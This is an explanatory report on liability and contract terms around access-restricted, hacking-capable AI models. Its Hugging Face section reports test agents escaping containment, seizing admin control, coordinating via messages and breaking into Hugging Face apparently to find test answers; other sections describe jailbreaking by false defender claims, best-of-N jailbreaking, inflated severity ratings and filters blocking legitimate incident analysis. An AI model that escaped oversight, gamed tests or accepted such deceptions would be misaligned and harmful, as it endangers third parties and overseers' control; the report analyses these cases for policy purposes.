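B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year, including the trouble it causes legitimate users, and would prevent an attack that does $1 billion of damage. If a weak model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling the attack, the expected loss is $100,000 and the developer can reasonably leave the filter out. If a stronger model raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million, and leaving it out is negligent. Nobody has good values for P, so the formula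 is more useful for organising an argument than for settling one.

The developer can often prevent misuse with little effort because one filter protects every potential victim. But the bank knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether the programmer has a legitimate reason to test a supplier's network. The bank could also withhold the tool from staff who don't need it.

Responsibility also depends on who could see the misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who had reported a user to OpenAI. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict the account. If that is true, OpenAI is in a worse position than a company that never heard of the problem. Developers monitor their most capable models more closely and keep more records, so they will less often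 be able to say they didn't know. Zero data retention has the opposite effect. If the bank has the only record of what its staff asked, it should carry more of the duty to check.

Profit is the weakest ground for holding a company responsible. A company isn't at fault merely because it got paid. But a seller can insure against harm and include the cost in its price, which is one reason to make sellers pay for defects even when they were careful. Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its best general model, so it had some room to include that cost.

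A user with trusted access has usually given their name and promised to test only systems they have permission to test, so they can't easily claim a misunderstanding if they attack a stranger's network. An anonymous user has agreed to little more than the general terms, and a victim may never find out who they are. Verifying users also opens the developer to blame if it does so badly. If it approves a front company based on forged papers, for example, a victim can argue that the check was careless.

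### Negligence and product liability in the United States

To win a negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that courts will hold AI developers to the standard of a professional, which is higher than the standard for an everyday user. It also questions developers who confidently predict great benefits from their models but say that the harms are impossible to predict.

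A developer's most natural defence is that a user broke the chain of causation by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that the developer would have to prove who the user was, that they jailbroke the model, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. Identity checks make it much easier to prove who the user was. But American courts often reject this kind of defence when the crime is the one the precaution was supposed to prevent. A landlord who never repairs a broken lock can't put all the blame on the burglar, and a plaintiff may make the same argument against a developer that installed weak filters against hackers.

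Product liability deals with defective designs and missing warnings, and in many states the victim can win some of these claims without proving carelessness. The court first has to accept that an AI system is a product and not a service or a form of speech. Several cases have got past this stage:

- In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims over an algorithm's design go ahead, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports.
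- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his death. She also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the language model behind the chatbot.

The *Garcia* ruling matters most for the supply chain because it suggests a victim may be able to sue a model's developer over a product that someone else built and sold. But both rulings only allowed the claims to continue. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, have brought similar claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. McGuireWoods (2025), an American law firm, described the legal theories in this area as untested.

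These cases concern injury and death, which courts compensate more readily than financial loss. Under the economic loss rule, a business that has lost only money often can't recover it through product liability, and sometimes can't through negligence either. Most of the damage from a cyberattack is financial, such as repairs, lost sales and staff time. The bank's supplier would have a better claim against the programmer, who broke the law, than against the developer.

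### Dividing the bill

The programmer probably can't pay. Suppose the damage is $10 million, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the programmer, 25% on the developer and 15% on the software company. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the supplier gets $4 million from the developer and the software company and bears the other $6 million itself. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect all $10 million from the developer, which then has to try to recover the others' shares.

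Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half the fault. If damages were $10 million, a developer found 49% responsible would owe $4.9 million, while one found 51% responsible could owe the full amount. Juries may adjust their percentages to avoid results they consider unfair. Some states also deny compensation to victims who were mostly to blame, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries in those states were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50%. This evidence is only suggestive because states also differ in other ways.

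Lawmakers have started to address how to divide liability between developers and deployers. Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced its earlier AI Act, divides fault between them according to how much each was to blame. But it covers only discrimination claims over consequential decisions that an automated system influenced, so it wouldn't help the supplier. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

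California's AB 316, signed in 2025, bars anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else, such as another company involved, was more at fault.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU consumers have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

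The directive makes the manufacturer liable, along with a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that this includes a business selling an AI agent under its own brand. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. In the example, a victim could sue the software company over the assistant and the developer over the model inside it. The bank, which only uses the assistant, would generally not be liable under these rules.

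A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market takes on a manufacturer's liability. Unlike the Commission's guideline for the AI Act, the directive has no compute test. Where other safety rules don't set a standard, a modification is substantial, roughly, if it goes beyond what the manufacturer planned for and changes or increases the danger. A company that cheaply strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells the result could well meet that test. Someone who gives the same modified model away as a hobby probably wouldn't be liable, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

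Several other rules help victims:

- If more than one company is liable, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.
- A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.
- A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the link or defect is likely.

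The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. A developer that has published a description of the danger will find this defence hard to use.

Even so, the directive covers little of the harm that led companies to restrict their cyber models. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A company cannot claim for an attack on its network, nor can a person who has only lost money. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave losses from an AI agent with the customer.

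The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but the Commission withdrew it. Incidents with AI agents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left, including harm a system does during testing, before its developer has sold it to anyone. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagreed over bringing such rules back.

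### What carries over from cloud computing

Cloud companies have divided security work with their customers for years under the shared responsibility model. AWS protects its data centres, hardware and basic software, while customers protect what they put there, partly by choosing who can log in and setting up their firewalls correctly. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server has to update the operating system itself, while one that rents a finished application leaves most of the work to the provider.

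In 2019 an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall and took Capital One's data on about 100 million Americans, which the bank had stored with AWS. A banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million. The bank took most of the blame because configuring the firewall was the customer's responsibility.

The basic idea that each party should secure what it controls transfers well to AI. The bank should manage its staff's accounts, the software company should limit which files and tools the assistant can reach, and the developer should maintain the model's training and filters. The sliding division of responsibility transfers too. Running an open-weight model is like renting a bare server, because the user has to provide all the safeguards. A product like Claude Security is closer to a finished application, where the customer chooses which code to scan and Anthropic controls nearly everything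 else.

The comparison with cloud computing fails where the parties' contributions mix. A cloud customer can check whether a folder is open to the public, but whether a model will help with an attack depends on the developer's training, the software company's instructions and the user's wording together, and none of the parties can test every combination. The developer can also change the division of responsibility without asking the others, for example by changing a filter overnight. Unlike a rented server, an AI agent might look for other computers to break into during a task that nobody considered dangerous.

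A bigger limitation is that shared responsibility is an arrangement between a provider and its customer. It may settle which of them should have prevented an attack, but the supplier whose network the programmer broke into never agreed to it. A court could hold both companies liable to the supplier and use their agreement only to decide how they split the payment.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

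In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built their own software around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and the operators stepped in at only a few decision points. The campaign targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

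The operators chose the targets, set up the deception and decided what to steal. Anthropic controlled the model's training, the accounts and the monitoring. The targets controlled their own defences. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-run campaigns had until then relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

The operators are clearly the most to blame, but the victims have little chance of getting compensation from a group that works for a foreign government. The organisations they broke into lost data and had to repair their own systems. Anthropic paid for its investigation, closed the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

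The case against Anthropic is fairly weak. The attackers had lied to the model, and most of their other tools were unsophisticated and open source. Anthropic was also the only party that could see activity against all thirty targets, and it used this to stop the campaign. The best counterargument is that the lie was simple. The operators claimed to be defenders, and the model had no way to check.

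That argument would be stronger if the same thing happened today. Anthropic has since created access tiers because it can't take a user's claim to be a tester on trust, and it asks for evidence before allowing certain kinds of security work. If a spy now got the same help from one of its strongest models just by making that claim, a victim could point to Anthropic's own rules. If the spy had passed verification, the dispute would be about how carefully Anthropic had checked.

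### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, with no outside user involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that customers get so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

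OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In May, agents running on its models began leaving each other messages in a software service inside the research environment, and some agents got onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It shut the service down, repaired it and resumed the tests two days later.

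The agents then found another way out, and the main intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. It has since accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

| Party | What it controlled | What it cost them |
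|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models, the missing safeguards, the test environment and the monitoring | The investigation, lost research time and lawsuits |
| JFrog, which makes the software service | Flaws in its product, which OpenAI ran on its own machines | Repairing the flaws |
| Hugging Face | Its servers and the way they processed uploaded data | The clean-up, outside investigators and access to five customer datasets |
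| Some Hugging Face users | Access keys that had become public | Misuse of their accounts |
| A few other online services | Accounts and tools that the agents used along the way | Limited misuse to look into |

JFrog, Hugging Face and the careless users each left an opening, but almost every ground for responsibility points to OpenAI. Its models carried out the attack, it was running the test because it expected them to be good at hacking, and it had the logs. Keeping the tests paused until it understood the May and June incidents would have been a small burden compared with the damage. It also stood to benefit from the results.

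The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack. This is accurate, but Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models had "gone rogue", because it draws attention away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. They consider the attack mostly a failure of containment. Access tiers would not have prevented it, since they control what customers can do and no OpenAI customer was involved.

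Safeguards on other companies' models made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access.

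### The lawsuits and the FTC inquiry

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from entering computer systems without permission, including through its agents. It isn't asking for damages. LASST argues that it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

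LASST relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents. It also relies on California's anti-hacking law, but that claim may be harder to prove. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". OpenAI's records suggest that staff missed or underestimated warnings, which supports a claim of negligence better than a claim that they knew an attack on another company would follow.

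California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that its practices are a public nuisance and that it misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

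The tug operator in the 1932 case similarly argued that few tugs had radios at the time. The court still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So showing that a problem is common isn't a complete defence, though it may affect how harshly a court judges OpenAI.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and change how it works, which could cost far more.

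The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October. The agency is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so a developer that publicly promises to restrict a dangerous model and then doesn't could face enforcement action even if nobody has been hurt.

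None of these proceedings is designed to compensate Hugging Face, which has the clearest losses and isn't a party to the LASST suit. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for researchers and developers working on cyber defence, and for complete records of what the models had done. If Hugging Face never sues, these cases may produce rules about how developers must run their tests without deciding what a developer owes the company its models attacked.

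## What changes for products built on a restricted model?

The maker of the coding assistant in the earlier example only partly controls the product it sells. It has promised the banks a certain quality of service and degree of secrecy. If it builds on a model above a capability threshold, the model developer's terms can make both promises harder to keep.

### The terms, clause by clause

Anthropic's "Covered Models" are models that cross capability thresholds and need extra safeguards. So far these are the versions of Fable and Mythos released since June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the extra rules apply on every platform that offers these models. OpenAI attaches its strictest conditions to Daybreak, its trusted access programme.

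| Clause | Anthropic directly | Anthropic's models through a cloud platform | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside a product for customers | Fable: yes. Mythos: approved participants only | The same, and the platform's own policies apply too | No; internal security work only |
| Records | Requests and answers, for at least 30 days | The same period; Amazon Bedrock keeps the data within AWS | Approval doesn't include zero data retention |
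| Zero data retention | Temporary, for eligible customers' internal applications | The same; on AWS until 31 December 2026 | Separate approval, plus extra monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Set-up | The customer turns on retention for a workspace | The customer turns it on in its cloud account | An administrator enables it for chosen staff or projects |
| Loss of access | No liability for a suspension | Anthropic takes no responsibility for the platform | No contract or purchase guarantees access |

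Under OpenAI's rules, customers can't resell Daybreak's reduced refusals or build them into a product. The software company could use Daybreak to secure its own code but couldn't pass the same abilities on to the banks. A bank with its own Daybreak Red approval might therefore get an exploit from OpenAI's Codex that the coding assistant refuses to write, even though both use the same model. OpenAI directs companies with external products to a separate partner programme.

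Builders also have to pass some duties on to their users. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, apply its usage policy and list of supported countries to the customer's users as well as the customer. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a bank that gives its staff Claude on a Team or Enterprise plan must tell them that the bank can see their data, and get any consent the law requires. The software company would be wise to record which user sent each request, so that if an alert arrives, it can suspend one programmer's access instead of the whole bank's.

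Anthropic's Commercial Terms give a builder little protection if it loses access to the model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a June 2025 version in its *Provision record*. Under that version, Anthropic can suspend the service if, for instance, one of its own suppliers cuts it off, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses, including lost data and profits. ConductAtlas also notes that Anthropic and its customers indemnify each other over intellectual property, but this covers disputes over things like copyright, not outages or cyberattacks.

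For beta services, Anthropic offers no indemnity and limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is less. It can also end a trusted access programme with whatever notice the programme's terms require, which may be none.

### Why a developer that sees less allows less

A filter that judges each request separately can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt and hopes that one gets through. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of passing the filter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 versions passes is

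1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A developer that stores customers' requests is much more likely to notice 300 nearly identical ones from a single customer than a developer that deletes each request after answering it. Stored requests also help the developer detect stolen accounts, because a thief is likely to use an account differently from its owner.

A developer that can't investigate misuse afterwards has to rely on its filters, so it will tend to block more in advance or withhold its more permissive models. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models both on third-party platforms and for customers with zero data retention.

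This creates extra work for customers with duties of confidentiality. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies said that adding a new firm that stores their data means notifying all their customers and updating contracts. If the software company had promised 40 banks that no outside firm would store their code, it would have to notify all 40 and update their contracts before it could use Fable.

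CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstated the legal barrier when it reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR sets conditions for storing personal data but doesn't ban keeping it for 30 days. For American health data, Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a separate agreement that doesn't require zero data retention. But a law firm that has promised its clients stricter secrecy than the law requires still has to keep that promise.

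Anthropic's rule also gave its competitors an advantage. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule "a big unforced error" because OpenAI and others still offered zero data retention. Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course once it saw the effect on revenue.

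### Monitoring without handing over the data

Both developers have since designed automated systems that look across many requests for patterns that suggest misuse, while letting the customer keep the records in storage it controls. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

When an alert is raised, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem and can act against the account, but its staff don't see the content. Anthropic sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff review them. This works well when a bank's employee is misusing the model, but less well when the customer is the attacker. A front company that had passed the identity checks would be reviewing its own alerts, so Anthropic would have to rely more on the filters that check requests as they arrive.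 OpenAI's design handles that case better, but a customer that wants to appeal may have to share some of the content it was trying to protect.

Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. They also need their own people to read the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. And they lose some features. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once to be processed later. A customer that uses its own encryption key also can't make a Covered Model answer in a fixed data format, which many products rely on.

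Until the new system reaches everyone, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention, but only for their own internal applications. The coding assistant doesn't qualify automatically because the software company sells it to others. For some products, the option can be extended to business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic, so the software company would have to negotiate those terms.

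Anyone sending private data to a model should ask where it is stored, how long it is kept and what is done with it, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. For the banks, the answers depend partly on where the software company buys the model. AWS offers Fable 5.1 through its own service, Amazon Bedrock, and through Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data. On Bedrock, AWS keeps it for human safety review and doesn't have to share it with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement. A bank that already stores its data with AWS may find Bedrock easier to approve. Anthropic's terms still cover its processing of data from cloud platforms, so the bank's lawyers should read both companies' terms.

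### When a request is blocked inside a product

When Anthropic blocks a request, the software that sent it receives a normal response rather than an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response is marked as a refusal and usually labelled with a category such as cyber or biology. If Anthropic blocks the request before the model has written anything, the response contains no text, so a coding assistant that checks only for errors could show the programmer an empty box.

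Builders can ask Anthropic to pass blocked requests to another model automatically. They can name up to three models from a permitted list or let Anthropic choose. The list can change, so checking it is safer than hard-coding a name. The documentation for a UK AISI testing tool lists Opus 4.8 as the only fallback for Fable 5, while Anthropic's *Fallback credit* also allows Opus 5. Amazon Bedrock doesn't support automatic fallback, so builders there have to resend blocked requests to another model from their own software.

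Each response from Anthropic includes the name of the model that produced it, and builders should store that name with the answer. After one request falls back from Fable to a weaker model, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses don't contain the usual marker of a switch, because the requests were never sent to Fable.

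Testers can also miss the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Code tool recorded it in a separate log event, so a tester who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because of the 30-day retention rule, so outsiders had less evidence about the model.

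Users may not understand why a request was blocked. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If a bank keeps a malware sample in its code to test a virus scanner, a programmer who asks a harmless question about the folder containing it could trigger the filter. An attacker could perhaps plant text that triggers the filter to make the assistant less useful.

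A developer's own instructions can also cause a block. Some developers tell a model to write out its reasoning before answering, often in a section labelled scratchpad. On Fable, this can trigger a filter against extracting the model's reasoning, and Anthropic offers no fallback for these blocks. The recommended fix is to change the instructions, for example by asking for a short explanation of the answer, rather than to send the same request to Opus.

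Blocks in the middle of an answer are harder to handle. If the product shows text as it arrives, Opus can continue from where Fable stopped. But if Fable's last output was an instruction for the assistant to run a command on the programmer's computer, the builder has to remove that instruction before continuing the conversation. A retry sometimes also repeats searches or other work that Anthropic's tools had already done, and the builder pays for that work twice.

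Anthropic doesn't charge for a cyber request that it blocks before any output, but it does charge for a blocked biology request. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked biology request with 200,000 tokens of new documents would cost $1.60, and the answer from Opus would cost extra. Anthropic charges for these requests to make large-scale attempts to get around the filters more expensive. It applies the charge where it finds few false alarms, but a legitimate user whose request is blocked by mistake still pays.

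The builder also needs enough spare capacity on the weaker model. If the assistant sends 2,000 requests a minute and Anthropic blocks 5% of them, the builder needs room for 100 requests a minute on Opus. With less capacity, some programmers will get refusals at busy times even though the fallback is set up correctly.

A product should also show users when the model has changed, as Anthropic's own apps do. Otherwise a bank could receive a clean report on its code and assume Fable wrote it, when a weaker model had done the search and perhaps missed a flaw.

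### The June withdrawal from the customers' side

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026 without giving customers useful notice. It kept all its other models running, so a product that could switch to Opus could keep working at lower quality. A product that sent every request to Fable 5 would have stopped working until someone changed it.

The automatic fallback probably wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic uses it only when a safety filter declines a request. If the model is overloaded or the server fails, Anthropic returns the error to the product. Even a builder that has prepared for refusals therefore needs a separate way to switch models during an outage.

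Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which limited the damage. Few companies could have rebuilt a product around it in that time, and most still had a version that worked with an older model. The episode shows how quickly access can disappear, but a similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would probably hurt them much more.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. This fits the suspension clause that ConductAtlas quotes. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, did so over the government's order.

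Even a full refund of fees would have covered only part of a builder's loss. Suppose the software company pays $40,000 a month for the model and earns $400,000 a month from the assistant. If the assistant fails for 18 days of a 30-day month, the company would get back $24,000 in fees but could lose up to $240,000 in revenue. It might also owe the banks compensation if it had promised them reliable service with no exception for losing access to the model.

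Because Anthropic had tightened the filters by the time it restored Fable 5, builders didn't get back quite the same product.

### What builders can do, and what it costs

The cheapest protection is to keep an older model from the same developer ready as a backup. This would have been enough in June, and it also covers most blocked requests, but it doesn't help if the developer suspends the builder's whole account. The builder also has to test every product change on both models, pay for spare capacity and accept weaker results on the hardest tasks.

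In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues advise companies to design their systems so that they can swap models. A second supplier can serve as a backup if a company loses access to a restricted model, but the company has to adapt its instructions and tools, repeat its tests and ask its customers to approve another company that handles their data. Switching in the middle of a task also loses information. Even Anthropic's Opus can't read the internal reasoning that Fable 5.1 leaves in a conversation, so Anthropic removes it, and an agent that has worked for hours may have to reconstruct part of its plan.

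The newest models from two American suppliers can also be unavailable to most builders at the same time. In the last days of June, Fable 5 was offline and OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Older models from both companies remained available, so having two suppliers would still have protected a builder that didn't depend on the newest model. Running an open-weight model on its own machines makes a builder less dependent on both suppliers, but the builder then has to pay for the hardware and provide the safeguards itself.

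Builders can also group their customers by how much confidentiality they need. Anthropic lets a company turn on 30-day retention for one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others, so the software company could offer Fable to banks that accept the retention and Opus to those that don't. It would then have to maintain two versions of the assistant, and its most cautious customers would get the weaker one.

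A builder can ask the developer for a contract that includes advance notice of tighter filters, new retention rules and withdrawals, and the right to leave and recover prepaid fees. Small companies will usually have to accept the standard terms. Larger ones have more bargaining power but may have to give up the discount they would get for committing to a certain amount of spending. A notice clause can't delay a government order that takes effect immediately, so it is most useful against changes the developer chooses to make.

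Anthropic emails customers when it updates its main commercial terms, usage policy or supported regions. That list doesn't include the help page where it designates Covered Models, so somebody at the software company should check the page regularly.

The builder has more control over its contracts with its own customers. It can reserve the right to substitute another model, and exclude liability if a developer or government withdraws one. Hayes and colleagues also advise against promising features that require access to an unreleased model on its first day, because government review could delay the release. The substitution and liability clauses are easy to write, but they shift some of the risk to the bank, which may ask for a lower price or a right to approve the replacement. The bank might reasonably insist on approval if the assistant checks its payment systems.

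Collecting users' nationalities is harder to justify. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Nationality records wouldn't have kept the coding assistant running in June, because Anthropic cut off everyone. They would help only if a future order allowed the developer to rely on its customers' checks, and until then the company would hold more sensitive information about its users. Anthropic's option of processing requests only in the United States, which costs 10% more for Fable 5.2, wouldn't have helped either, because the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the country.

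For a small software company, an older model as a fallback and realistic customer contracts are probably the best value. A second supplier is easier to justify if an outage would stop the customer's business, as it might for a bank that relies on the assistant to find and fix flaws during an attack. Either way, the company should send some real work through the fallback every few weeks, since an untested replacement may fail when needed.

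## Does restricting access reduce harm?

Access restrictions burden developers, customers and builders considerably, so they are justified only if they prevent some harm. They can prevent harm if defenders use the extra time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, because Anthropic gave the project's partners a model that hardly anyone else could use and has published some of the results.

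### What Glasswing members found and fixed

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

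Anthropic's update does not give the number of the 10,000 vulnerabilities that the partners had fixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release.

Records are better for open-source software because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and keeps a public dashboard. The engineer Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) last updated its figures on 2 November.

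| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in 164 days, or about 100 a month. Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month over the same period, so the number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to 4,458. At 100 a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

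The actual situation is probably somewhat better. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, so the main shortage is of people with time to do the work.

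The severity ratings also appear somewhat inflated. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real but only 62% were that severe. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's dashboard and its detailed ledger showed different numbers of fixes, 421 on one and 202 on the other. If the partners also relied on Claude's ratings, the figure of 10,000 serious flaws is probably too high.

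### The missing comparison group

Nobody knows how many of these flaws the same organisations would have found without Mythos Preview. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to find 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

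The model was only part of the reason for this large jump. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits much better techniques for steering the models and filtering out bad reports. With those techniques, Mozilla could have found more than 22 flaws using Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also chosen partners that maintained important software and given them free credits, so the partners' results don't show what an average company would achieve.

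A fair test would give the model to a random half of the qualified applicants, then compare how many flaws each half fixed and how many break-ins each suffered. The organisations that joined in June could have served as a rough comparison group for those that joined in April, although the two groups came from different industries.

Some of the flaws would have been fixed anyway. Garrity found 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is a small number, but Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of its findings by then, and other people will probably find more of the rest before Anthropic reports them.

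A bigger problem is that Glasswing's results show the benefit of giving defenders a model, not the benefit of keeping it from everyone else. Mozilla would also have had Mythos Preview if Anthropic had put it on general sale. The restriction reduced harm further only if it kept out attackers who would have used the model before Mozilla finished its repairs, and nobody can measure how many such attacks it prevented, if any.

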